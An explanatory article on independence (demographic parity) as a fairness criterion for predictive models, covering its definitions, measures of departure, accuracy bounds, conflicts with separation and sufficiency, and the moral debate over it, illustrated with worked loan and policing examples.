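# Independence as a Fairness Criterion: Full Independence, Equal Means and Variances, and Methods for Reaching Them

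## What it means for predictions to be independent of a sensitive attribute

Independence is a fairness criterion for predictive models. A model satisfies it when its predictions carry no information about a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that the predictions should not reflect. If a bank's model approves 40% of the men who apply for a loan, independence requires it to approve 40% of the women who apply.

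Many writers call the criterion demographic parity or statistical parity. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to the Python library Fairlearn, also lists the names "group fairness" and "disparate impact". Disparate impact is also a concept in US labour law, but the law only loosely inspired the metric. Weerts warns in *Group Fairness Metrics* that a model can satisfy the metric without complying with the law.

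In 1971, Richard Darlington included independence among four possible criteria of fairness for educational tests, all stated as correlations, according to the historical notes in *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023). Machine learning researchers took up the criterion around 2009. In December of that year, *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009) set the task of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. The paper argued for independence on the grounds that training labels can be untrustworthy. If a biased decision process produced the past records, or if the records came from sources with different labelling standards, a model that learns from them will reproduce the bias. The constraint applies in the same way, however, when the labels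 are accurate.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Each person has features X, such as income and credit history, a sensitive attribute A, and a response Y, which is the outcome the model predicts. X may or may not include A. The model turns the features into a score f(X). A decision-maker then picks a cut-off t and says yes (Ŷ = 1) to everyone who scores at least t and no (Ŷ = 0) to everyone else.

A hypothetical lender has two groups of 100 applicants each. In Group 1, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in Group 2, 30 would. The response Y equals 1 for an applicant who would repay, so the base rates (the share of each group with a positive response) are 60% and 30%.

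For decisions, independence requires that

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b.

The probability on each side is a selection rate, the share of a group that gets a yes. The formula uses only each applicant's group and the decision they receive. If the two groups are the same size, a lender who approves 45 applicants from each satisfies the condition, while one who approves 60 from Group 1 and 30 from Group 2 violates it.

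Independence is symmetric, so knowing that somebody got a loan doesn't help an observer infer that person's group. But if the lender approves 60 applicants from Group 1 and 30 from Group 2, two in three borrowers come from Group 1, even though the groups are the same size.

### Scores and cut-offs

Many models deliver only a score, and a human being decides what to do with it. For scores the criterion has to cover the whole distribution. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, write it as

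Pr(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = Pr(f(X) ≥ z) for every group a and every value z.

Independence requires that, for every number z, the same share of each group scores at least z. These shares completely determine a group's score distribution, so every group must also have the same average score, the same spread and the same proportion of very high scores.

If a score is independent of the sensitive attribute, so are the decisions made by applying a cut-off to it. A decision with cut-off t accepts people with f(X) ≥ t, so the selection rate in group a is Pr(f(X) ≥ t | A = a). This rate is equal across groups by definition, because t is one of the values z. Since this is true for any t, the decision-maker can choose the cut-off later, or change it every year, without breaking independence. Conversely, if the decisions are independent at every possible cut-off, so is the score.

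A score that is independent of group guarantees equal pass rates only if all groups face the same cut-off, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out. Suppose scores in two groups are both normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 10. The score is then independent of group. But if one group needs 60 to pass and the other needs 70, half of the first group passes and 16% of the second.

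Parity at a single cut-off is a much weaker property than independence of the score. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) calls independence of the score "strong demographic parity", and *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) likewise separates a strong version for scores from a weak one for decisions. A second example shows how much the two can differ. Two groups of equal size, P and Q, have normally distributed scores. P has mean 60 and standard deviation 10, while Q has mean 50 and standard deviation 15. At a cut-off of 75, 6.7% of P and 4.8% of Q pass. A cut-off of 80 is two standard deviations above the mean in both P (60 + 2 × 10) and Q (50 + 2 × 15), so 2.3% of each group passes. The decisions at that cut-off are independent of group membership, but the scores are far from independent, because P's mean is ten points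 higher.

An auditor who saw only the decisions at the cut-off of 80 would find nothing wrong. For this reason, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object in *Retiring ΔDP* to the common practice of reporting the gap at a single cut-off as conclusive. They give the example of college admissions, where the cut-off has to change from year to year with the number of places and applicants.

### Three measures of departure

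Exact independence is rare in practice, so people measure how far a model is from it. The simplest measure is the difference in selection rates. With more than two groups, people usually report the largest difference between any two. Another measure is the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one, where 1 means parity and 0 means that nobody in one group is selected. US employment guidelines use this ratio, with four-fifths as the threshold. If the lender in the loan example approves exactly the people who would repay, the difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5.

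Weerts gives an example with three groups, using invented hiring data and a standard logistic regression. The model selects 14.9% of women, 22.6% of men and 10.8% of non-binary applicants, which gives a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of 0.48. Both figures compare men with non-binary applicants, though readers can't tell that from the figures alone. Both are also imprecise, because the test data include only 102 non-binary applicants, of whom the model selects 11. Selecting three more would have raised the ratio to 0.61.

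Difference and ratio both depend on the cut-off. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance removes that dependence by taking the largest difference in selection rates over all cut-offs:

KS = max over t of | Pr(f(X) ≥ t | A = a) − Pr(f(X) ≥ t | A = b) |.

It equals zero exactly when the score is independent of the attribute, as *Optimization Hierarchy for Fair Statistical Decision Problems* (Aswani and Olfat, 2019) shows for two groups. A zero difference at one cut-off does not guarantee independence. The measures for groups P and Q are as follows.

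| Cut-off | Share of P that passes | Share of Q that passes | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio, lower to higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 81.6% | 47.3% | 34.3 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 25.2% | 24.8 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 6.7% | 4.8% | 1.9 | 0.72 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0.13% | 0.38% | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, about 0.34, which occurs at a cut-off of about 51. Above 80 the order of the groups reverses because Q's scores, though lower on average, are more spread out.

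Which cut-off is worst also depends on whether we compare pass rates by their difference or their ratio. By the difference, 51 is far worse than 90, but by the ratio 90 is worse, since a member of Q is nearly three times as likely to pass there as a member of P. When few people pass, every difference is small, and only the ratio can show a large relative gap. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio is always close to 1, and comparing rejection rates instead can help.

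Agarwal and colleagues compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between each group and the whole population, whereas Aswani and Olfat compute it between the two groups. When the groups are the same size, the population's share of predictions at or below any threshold is halfway between the groups' shares, so Agarwal and colleagues' distance is half as large (0.17 instead of 0.34 for P and Q). A tolerance of 0.05 is therefore twice as strict under Aswani and Olfat's definition.

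The distance also depends only on what share of each group passes a cut-off, not on how far apart the scores are. If everyone in one group scores 50 and everyone in the other scores 51, the distance is 1, its maximum, because a cut-off of 51 passes one whole group and fails the other. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gap over all cut-offs instead of taking the largest gap, so in this case it is one point. Jiang and colleagues build on the Wasserstein distance, and Han and colleagues recommend it as a measure of parity, calling it the area between the two cumulative curves.

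### Why leaving out the attribute is not enough

Withholding A from the model does not guarantee independence, because other features can be correlated with A. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, calls this approach the folk theory of fair machine learning and uses ZIP codes to illustrate the problem. The loan example can show the same problem with numbers.

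Suppose the applicants live in two districts, North and South. In both groups, 70% of applicants in the North would repay and 20% of those in the South would. Of the 100 applicants in Group 1, 80 live in the North, compared with 20 of the 100 in Group 2. So 56 + 4 = 60 people in Group 1 would repay and 14 + 16 = 30 in Group 2, which matches the base rates. A model with district as its only feature gives everyone in the North a score of 0.7 and everyone in the South a score of 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2.

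Although A was never an input to the model, the groups' selection rates differ by 60 percentage points, twice the difference in their base rates. The cut-off turns a moderate difference in scores into a single decision for everyone in a district, and the groups are spread unevenly across districts.

Dropping the district too might work if it is the one strong proxy. It is harder to remove information about A when it is spread across many features, each only weakly related to A. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a browsing history. A visit to one particular website is slightly more common among women, which is of little use for guessing anyone's sex, but a few hundred such features together allow a good guess. Suppose the features are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and independent of one another within each group, and the averages of two equally large groups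 differ by 0.2 on every feature. One feature then allows a correct guess about group membership 54% of the time, a hundred features 84%, and four hundred 98%. With that many features, a model that would have used A can reconstruct it from the rest, so deleting the column for A changes the predictions little.

A sensitive attribute can sometimes be reconstructed from data that nobody would expect to reveal it. Photographs of the retina, for example, reveal a person's sex with very high accuracy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a start-up that predicts income from the genome. In the United States, such a model could do better than guessing simply because DNA encodes ancestry and ancestry correlates with income. Deleting a few genetic markers would not remove this information.

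Insurers face the same problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that ignoring group membership is not an effective way to make a risk model fair, though it notes that people in the industry sometimes treat premiums set this way as fair by definition.

Omitting A guarantees independence only when the remaining features, taken together, are independent of A. In that case, no function of them can depend on A. A short, hand-picked list of features may come close to this, but a large data set rarely will unless someone deliberately alters it. Checking still requires A, because all three measures above depend on knowing who belongs to which group.

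### Two criteria that use the response

Independence involves only the predictions and the sensitive attribute A, while its two main alternatives, separation and sufficiency, also involve the response Y. Separation, also known as equalized odds, requires predictions to be independent of A among people with the same response. Applicants who would repay a loan then have the same chance of getting one in both groups, as do applicants who would not repay. Sufficiency, which is closely related to calibration within groups, requires the response to be independent of A among people with the same prediction, so applicants with a score of 0.7 repay at the same rate in Group 1 and Group 2.

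## Why the criterion ignores the outcome, and what follows when base rates differ

The definition of independence does not include the response Y, so a lender can change whom it accepts and still satisfy the criterion, as long as the number accepted from each group stays the same. Suppose it accepts 45 of the 100 applicants in Group 1 after careful assessment, and 45 of the 100 in Group 2 by lottery. In Group 1, where 60 applicants would repay, all 45 loans can go to people who would repay. In Group 2, where 30 would repay, an average of 13.5 loans go to such people. Both acceptance rates are 45%, so independence holds, as it would if the lender had carefully assessed both groups and accepted 45 from each.

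A perfect predictor, for which Ŷ = Y for every applicant, accepts each group at its base rate, so it violates independence whenever base rates differ. In the loan example, it accepts 60% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2. Accepting everybody satisfies independence, as does tossing a coin for each applicant. A perfect predictor always satisfies separation and sufficiency, so independence is the only one of the three criteria that can rule it out.

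### The least possible error

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out how many mistakes independence forces on a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. If the model satisfies independence, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

Err₁ is the share of Group 1 for whom the decision is wrong, and p₁ is the group's base rate. Err₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for Group 2.

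The proof starts within a single group. Each wrong acceptance raises the number accepted relative to the number who would repay, and each wrong rejection lowers it. So the selection rate minus the base rate equals the share wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. The size of that difference can't exceed the sum of the two shares, which is the group's error rate. If s is the selection rate, then

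|s − p₁| ≤ Err₁ and |s − p₂| ≤ Err₂.

Under independence, s is the same in both lines. By the triangle inequality, |p₁ − s| + |s − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|, which gives the bound.

This argument holds for any algorithm, set of features or amount of data, whether or not the model uses A. It also follows that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap.

In the loan example, the gap in base rates is 30 percentage points. Suppose the lender knows exactly who would repay and accepts 45 people from each group. In Group 1, it has to reject 15 people who would repay, an error rate of 15%. In Group 2, it accepts all 30 who would repay and 15 who would not, also an error rate of 15%. The two rates add up to 30%, the lowest total possible for a lender who satisfies independence.

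Other selection rates can give the same total number of mistakes but divide them differently between the groups. If the lender accepts 30 from each group, it rejects 30 people in Group 1 who would repay and makes no mistakes in Group 2. If it accepts 60 from each, it makes no mistakes in Group 1 and lends to 30 people in Group 2 who will not repay. Whether any of these mistakes is morally acceptable is a separate question.

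The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by size, whereas a model's overall error rate gives a small group little weight. Suppose Group 2 makes up 5% of applicants and the lender accepts 60% of each group. The decisions are then wrong for 30% of Group 2 but only 1.5% of all applicants, so a report that gave only the overall error rate would hide Group 2's high error rate.

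Allowing a small gap in selection rates lowers the bound by the size of that gap. For example, a lender who accepts 50 people from Group 1 and 40 from Group 2 can reduce the total to 20% by rejecting ten people in Group 1 who would repay and accepting ten in Group 2 who would not.

Real models usually make more mistakes than the bound requires, so the bound is a poor guide to how much accuracy they will lose by satisfying independence. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They added a penalty that made it harder to infer a person's sex from the network's internal features, and increased the penalty's weight in steps.

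| Weight of the penalty | Gap in selection rates (percentage points) | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0% | 20.1% |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 5 removed more than four fifths of the gap and increased the overall error rate by less than one percentage point. The last increase in the weight added another 3.5 points of error and barely reduced the gap. With a gap of 2.8 points, the bound is 16.9%, less than half the network's actual error. The results have no error margins, so small differences between rows may be noise.

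All of these errors are measured against the recorded response. Suppose that 60% of Group 2 would repay, but only 30% are recorded as repaying because the records are biased. A lender who accepts exactly the people who would repay then satisfies independence and makes no mistakes, but has a measured error rate of 30% in Group 2. The bound still holds for the recorded data, but here it measures the error in the records.

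### How the cost depends on the number of places

The bound counts every rejected applicant who would have repaid as an error. But 90 applicants would repay, so a lender with money for only 60 loans has to reject at least 30 of them with or without independence. To find what such a lender loses by satisfying independence, we can compare its results with those of a lender who makes the same number of loans without the requirement.

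Suppose both lenders can rank everyone who would repay above everyone who would not. The lender who satisfies independence makes 30 loans in each group, and all 60 borrowers repay. The other lender can't do better than that, so independence doesn't reduce the number of loans repaid, even though the error rates still add up to 30%.

| Places per group | Loans repaid with independence | Loans repaid without it | Repaid loans lost | Sum of the two error rates |
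|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30% |
| 40 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 30% |
| 45 | 75 | 90 | 15 | 30% |
| 50 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 30% |
| 60 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 30% |

The loss is greatest at 90 loans, the number of people who would repay. At 120 loans it is zero again, because both lenders accept all 90 of those people and 30 who would not repay.

With a less accurate ranking, independence can start to reduce the number of repaid loans earlier. For example, the model that uses only an applicant's district separates the North, where 70% of applicants would repay, from the South, where 20% would. Group 2 has only 20 applicants in the North. With 30 loans per group, ten of Group 2's loans go to applicants in the South, and the lender can expect 37 of the 60 loans to be repaid. Without the requirement, it would give all 60 loans to applicants in the North and expect 42 to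 be repaid.

### Numerical predictions

A similar bound holds when the response is a number, such as the amount a borrower repays. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) shows that under independence, the two groups' average absolute errors add up to at least the difference between their average responses. If Group 1 repays $6,000 on average and Group 2 repays $3,000, the two average errors add up to at least $3,000. The groups' average squared errors add up to at least half the square of the difference. In the example, the lowest total squared error comes from an average prediction of $4,500 for both groups, which is $1,500 away from each group's average repayment.

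These two bounds require only equal average predictions, so they also apply to mean parity, which is weaker than independence. Zhao's general theorem uses the whole distribution. Under independence, the two groups' average absolute errors must sum to at least the Wasserstein distance between their response distributions, which can be large even when the average responses are equal. Suppose everyone in one group repays $3,000, while in the other group half repay nothing and half repay $6,000. Both groups repay $3,000 on average, but the distance between their distributions is also $3,000, so the average absolute errors of any model that satisfies independence must sum to at least $3,000.

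How much accuracy a model loses under independence also depends on whether it could otherwise have used A. In one of Zhao's examples, the features have the same distribution in both groups, but every response is one unit below what the features suggest in one group and one unit above it in the other. If the groups are equally large, a model without A can't do better than to predict the value the features suggest. That prediction is already independent of group, so requiring independence doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. A model with A could have predicted every response exactly, but it can't do so if its predictions must be independent of group.

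When the response is noisy, so that even the best model makes errors, the guaranteed extra error is smaller and may be zero. Zhao trained neural networks on data about law students, with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' internal features. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the groups' predictions fell from 0.30 to 0.05, while the overall error changed from 0.034 to 0.035, within the variation between runs. When the model may use A, it achieves the smallest possible increase in squared error by moving both groups' scores to a common distribution.

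### Conflicts with sufficiency and separation

When base rates differ, independence is also incompatible with sufficiency and, for a useful prediction of a yes-or-no response, with separation.

For sufficiency, write S for the score and g(s) for the share of people with score s whose response is positive. Sufficiency means that g is the same function in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of g(S) over its members:

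p₁ = E[g(S) | A = 1] and p₂ = E[g(S) | A = 2].

Under independence, S has the same distribution in both groups, so the two averages are equal and p₁ = p₂. If the base rates differ, no score can satisfy both criteria. Even a useless score fails to satisfy both. If every applicant gets a score of 0.45, 60% of applicants repay in Group 1 and 30% in Group 2.

If the score is calibrated within each group, so that g(s) = s, its average in each group equals that group's base rate. In the loan example, these averages are 0.6 and 0.3. Equalising the averages is therefore enough to break calibration.

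The argument for separation uses two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive response who get a yes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative response who get one. Under separation both rates are the same in every group. The selection rate in Group 1 is then

s₁ = p₁ × TPR + (1 − p₁) × FPR = FPR + p₁ × (TPR − FPR),

and the same formula with p₂ gives the rate in Group 2. Subtracting one from the other leaves

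s₁ − s₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR).

Independence requires the left side to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR, which means people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would not. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same two conditions. The argument applies at every cut-off of a score, so if the base rates differ, a score that satisfies both criteria carries no information about the response.

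The lender with perfect knowledge who accepts 45 from each group shows both conflicts.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 45% | 45% |
| Share of accepted applicants who repay | 100% | 67% |
| Share accepted among those who would repay (TPR) | 75% | 100% |
| Share accepted among those who would not (FPR) | 0% | 21% |

The proof for separation works only if the response has two values. Suppose borrowers may repay everything, half or nothing. In one group, 25% would repay everything, 50% would repay half and 25% would repay nothing. In the other group, 50% would repay everything and 50% would repay nothing. A lender accepts everyone who would repay everything, a random half of those who would repay half, and nobody else. The lender therefore accepts 50% of each group, and people with the same response have the same chance of a loan. Independence and separation both hold,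 although the decisions are informative and the responses are distributed differently in the two groups.

Separation and sufficiency also conflict with each other, but a perfect score satisfies both. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no other score does when the response has two values and base rates differ.

### Satisfying the criteria by degrees

These proofs require each criterion to hold exactly. Smola and Smola also worked out how much predictive value is possible if a model may depart from independence and separation by a limited amount. For decisions, their bound in each group is

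|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / |p₁ − p₂|,

where the larger gap in error rates is the greater of the groups' differences in TPR and FPR. The quantity on the left is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one.

Suppose a lender serves two groups with repayment rates of 60% and 30%, and allows the groups' selection rates and error rates to differ by up to five percentage points each. TPR can then exceed FPR by at most 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. For example, the lender might accept 60% of the people who would repay and 27% of those who would not. If the base rates were 35% and 30%, the same tolerances would not limit accuracy.

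A lender can reach this bound by discarding information. Suppose a perfect predictor would accept 60 people from Group 1 and 30 from Group 2, but the lender rejects two thirds of all applicants at random and follows the prediction for the rest. It then accepts about 20 and 10, so the gap in selection rates falls from 30 points to 10. TPR falls from 1 to 1/3, while FPR stays at 0. Error rates remain equal between groups, but the gap in selection rates shrinks only in proportion to the predictive value.

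Smola and Smola compared three methods that try to remove group information from the features, using two data sets on income and one on reoffending. Most of the resulting models had much less predictive value than the bound allows for the gaps that remained. Randomised cut-offs chosen for each group reached the bound, up to a level of accuracy that depended on the data. Methods can therefore lose more accuracy than the conflict between the criteria requires.

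Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, measured all three criteria with mutual information. This quantity, written I(U; V), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent. The departure from independence is I(Ŷ; A). The departure from separation is the same quantity among people with the same response, I(Ŷ; A | Y), and the departure from sufficiency is I(Y; A | Ŷ). Their formulas for separation and sufficiency share two terms, and subtracting one formula from the other gives

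I(Y; A | Ŷ) − I(Ŷ; A | Y) = I(Y; A) − I(Ŷ; A).

I(Y; A) depends only on the data, so no choice of model can change it. If independence holds, I(Ŷ; A) is zero, and the departure from sufficiency is at least I(Y; A). The equation allows a model to move closer to independence and separation at the same time.

Hertweck and Räz tested this by training logistic regression models on data about income, credit and reoffending, with a penalty on one criterion at a time. Penalising departures from either independence or separation brought the models closer to both. Separation and sufficiency mostly did not improve together. Some of the joint improvement in independence and separation may reflect less informative predictions, because a model that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies both criteria exactly.

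How closely a model can meet either criterion in practice also depends on the data set. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) compared a constraint on selection rates with one on error rates. On a data set about students, the constraint on error rates reduced the gap it targeted by 64%, but the constraint on selection rates reduced its target gap by only 9%. On data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health survey, the reductions were 12% for the constraint on error rates and 81% for the one on selection rates.

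## Arguments over whether equal predictions are fair

Researchers disagree about whether fairness requires independence. Two papers did much to turn computer scientists against the criterion. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) argued that a decision-maker can satisfy it and still treat individuals in blatantly unfair ways. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) added that it rules out perfect prediction. *Group Fairness* (Räz, 2021) reexamined both papers and found the case against independence "rather weak".

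### Equal rates, badly chosen people

Dwork and colleagues' most troubling example is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a prejudiced employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups and interviews the 20 strongest from Group 1 and the 20 weakest from Group 2. The interview rates are equal, but nobody from Group 2 gets a job, and next year the employer can cite this record as a reason not to consider applicants from Group 2. Dwork and colleagues also mention a milder version that apparently occurs in practice. Some firms, knowing that auditors will count their interviews with minority candidates, interview enough of them but take little care to find the best.

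A decision-maker can also select equal shares of two groups while targeting part of one. An advertiser might show an advertisement to the same share of both groups, but choose people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are very unlikely to want it in the other. A lender could approve 45% of each group while rejecting everyone in Group 2 who is over 50.

Dwork and colleagues' remaining example involves no malice. In one group, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the other group does the reverse. A firm that doesn't know this and recruits from finance gets strong candidates from one group and weak ones from the other, even if it hires at equal rates. The example is a better argument against ignoring the sensitive attribute than against independence, because a firm that used the attribute could recruit engineering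 students from one group and finance students from the other, and still hire equal shares of both groups.

Hardt and colleagues worry that a lender can equalize acceptance rates while selecting carelessly in one group. A lender with long records on Group 1 and almost none on Group 2 may choose well in Group 1 and nearly at random in Group 2. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes an extreme case, in which an algorithm accepts 80% of men and matches that rate for women by drawing a random number from one to ten for each woman and rejecting her if it is nine or ten. In the loan example, filling Group 2's 45 places by lottery would lead to about twice as many defaults as careful selection.

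### Whether other criteria do better

Räz's main reply is that people can game separation and sufficiency too. The loan example shows how.

Suppose a lender could tell exactly who would repay, but chooses to score applicants by district alone. People with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups, so sufficiency holds exactly. The lender then rejects everyone in the South, including 4 of the 60 reliable borrowers in Group 1 and 16 of the 30 in Group 2. A lender who wanted to avoid Group 2 could exclude much of the group this way and still pass an audit for sufficiency.

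The lender could game separation by accepting 40 of the 60 reliable borrowers in Group 1, 20 of the 30 in Group 2, and nobody else. The true positive rate would be two thirds in both groups, and the false positive rate would be zero. The lender could also deliberately choose single mothers as the ten reliable borrowers it rejects in Group 2 and still satisfy separation.

Räz's reply therefore answers the complaint about targeting part of a group. All three criteria compare whole groups, so none of them measures what happens within a group.

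The reply is less convincing against careless selection. If the lender uses a lottery in Group 2, people there who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would not. Separation then requires the same to be true in Group 1, so the lender would have to ignore its good information about Group 1. This gives it a strong reason to collect better data on Group 2, which Hardt and colleagues count as one of the main advantages of their criterion. Independence gives it no such reason. A lender that wants its loans repaid still has its own reasons to choose the best 45 applicants in each group, but those reasons may be too weak to justify paying for better data on a small group.

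Separation also prevents the crudest form of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an employer chooses only unsuitable people from one group and only suitable people from the other. But it only accounts for differences in the recorded response. If the response is whether someone would pass a probation period, then among those who would pass, the employer can still invite the strongest from Group 1 and the weakest from Group 2.

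Dwork and colleagues proposed a different remedy, individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment. It needs a measure d(x, y) of how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. If M(x) is the treatment of person x, which may involve chance, and D measures how much two treatments differ, the requirement is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

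Individual fairness depends on the choice of d, and even with a good choice, it can be abused. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, showed that someone can "fold" a fair score and still satisfy the condition. For example, if most members of Group 2 score between 50 and 60, someone could leave scores below 50 unchanged, replace each score s between 50 and 60 with 100 − s, and subtract 20 from every score above 60. No two people's scores end up further apart than before, so individual fairness still holds. But a person who had 58 now has 42 and ranks below somebody who had 50. The strongest members of Group 2 in that range now rank below the weakest, much as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. Räz notes that adding a group criterion would prevent some manipulations of this kind.

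Dwork and colleagues themselves describe a case in which individual fairness without independence fails to protect a group. The group makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender shows a good offer to people with high scores and a worse one to people with low scores. If it replaces the worse offer with a hostile message that drives customers away, it loses 90% of the protected group but only 10% of everyone else. Independence would forbid this, but individual fairness allows it because everyone with a low score still gets the same treatment.

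A lender that had to meet both criteria in full could do little except treat everyone identically. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest "fair affirmative action", which requires independence between the groups but similar treatment of similar people only within each group. Their method also matches members of the protected group to the most similar people in the other group, which makes it harder to favour the weakest candidates on purpose.

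These examples show that independence isn't enough to make a decision fair, but they don't justify ignoring it, because every criterion in the comparison allows some unfair decision that another would rule out.

### The objection from perfect prediction

Hardt and colleagues also object that independence would rule out a policy of lending to everyone who will repay and no one else. The bound on error rates shows that this is true whenever repayment rates differ between groups.

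Real predictors are far from perfect, however, and Räz showed that accuracy and the other fairness criteria need not improve together when predictors are imperfect. Greater accuracy also need not move a model away from independence. The model that uses only an applicant's district is wrong about 25% of all applicants, and replacing it with a perfect predictor would remove every error and halve the gap in acceptance rates. So a bank with a poor model can often reduce the gap by improving the model, and has to sacrifice accuracy only to close whatever gap remains. This weakens the objection in practice, but the objection still applies to a bank whose model is already good.

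A deeper reply is that even a perfect prediction may not lead to the best decision. In *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, Foulds and Pan separate the statistical task of predicting a label from the economic task of deciding who gets something. Organisations often pick a label because it is easy to record. For example, a university may predict applicants' grades, although its aim is to choose whom to educate. Even a perfect forecast of grades would not settle how much weight the university should give to other aims, such as a more equal society.

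People disagree about whether equal predictions are fair in insurance. Under actuarial fairness, each customer pays a premium equal to their own expected cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* points out that if one group has a lower average risk than another, its members must pay less on average, which violates independence. Charging everyone the same premium, known as community rating, satisfies independence and treats equal risks equally, but it also treats unequal risks equally. People who prefer community rating for health insurance recognize that some customers are more likely to fall ill, but they think that sick people should not have to pay more.

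Hardt and colleagues also concede a limit of their criterion, which uses only the joint statistics of predictions, group membership and outcomes. Independence shares this limit, since it uses only the joint statistics of predictions and group membership. Two situations can have identical statistics and still call for different moral judgements, because the differences between groups have different causes. People therefore need to know those causes to decide whether independence is appropriate.

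### Real differences or biased measurement

*On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) frames this question as a gap between what a decision-maker wants to know and what it can observe. An employer wants to know how good applicants would be at the job, but sees only CVs, test results and interviews. The paper describes two possible assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the observations are accurate, so measured differences between groups are real. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so any measured difference must come from the measurement.

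The choice between worldviews matters because each supports a different fairness criterion. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) derives this link from the principle that a model's outputs should not differ between groups by more than the underlying quality does. If the groups are equal in that quality, their outputs must be equal too, which is independence. If the measured differences are real, the principle leads to separation. It also rules out some models that use accurate data, such as the district model, which doubles the difference between the groups.

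Neither assumption can be tested with the model's training data, which contain only the measured quantity. This is a serious problem in criminal justice. *An Algorithm for Removing Sensitive Information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2019) presents a way to remove information about race from the data used to train models that predict reoffending. Its premise is that arrest records reflect police activity as well as crime. If officers patrol some communities more heavily, people there are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour.

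Suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 300 in each group reoffend. The police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 30% in the other, so the records list 180 reoffenders in the first group and 90 in the second. A model that predicts these records perfectly will give the first group twice the average risk, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Independence removes this difference. An auditor who tested the corrected model against arrest records would still find that the same score goes with different arrest rates in the two groups. To pass the auditor's test, the model would have to reproduce the bias in policing.

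This conclusion depends heavily on the premise that both groups reoffend at the same rate. If 400 people in the more heavily policed group had reoffended and 300 in the other, the police would have recorded 240 and 90 of them. Making the predictions equal would then correct for the policing, but would also hide a real difference of ten percentage points. The best correction would leave a difference smaller than the recorded one but greater than zero, and finding it requires an estimate of how often the police detect offences in each group. Surveys that ask people about their own drug use can help with drug offences, but many other crimes have no comparable source.

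Independence also can't repair errors within a group. If the police concentrate on one neighbourhood, its residents will look more dangerous than equally law-abiding members of the same group who live elsewhere. Giving both groups the same distribution of scores still leaves those residents ranked as more dangerous than the others in their group.

The measurement argument also applies when the labels are human judgements. Foulds and Pan's examples include whether a CV suits a job and whether a post is offensive.

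### When the differences are real but unjust

Independence is easier to defend when it corrects measurement bias, because the correction makes predictions more accurate about what matters. Defending it is harder when groups really do differ because society has treated them differently. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, argue that the phrase "we're all equal" hides this harder case, because it could mean either that groups have equal abilities today or that they were born with equal potential and later developed it to different degrees. They call whatever makes groups develop their potential differently "life's bias".

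The philosopher Reuben Binns gives an example in which records show that women repay loans less often than men. The records may be wrong because lenders let men pay late without recording a default. Or they may be accurate because women are more likely to be single parents and so find it harder to repay. Hertweck and colleagues offer a moral reason to treat the two explanations alike. They argue that people are not responsible for how others mismeasure them or for the circumstances they grow up in, so neither should count against them.

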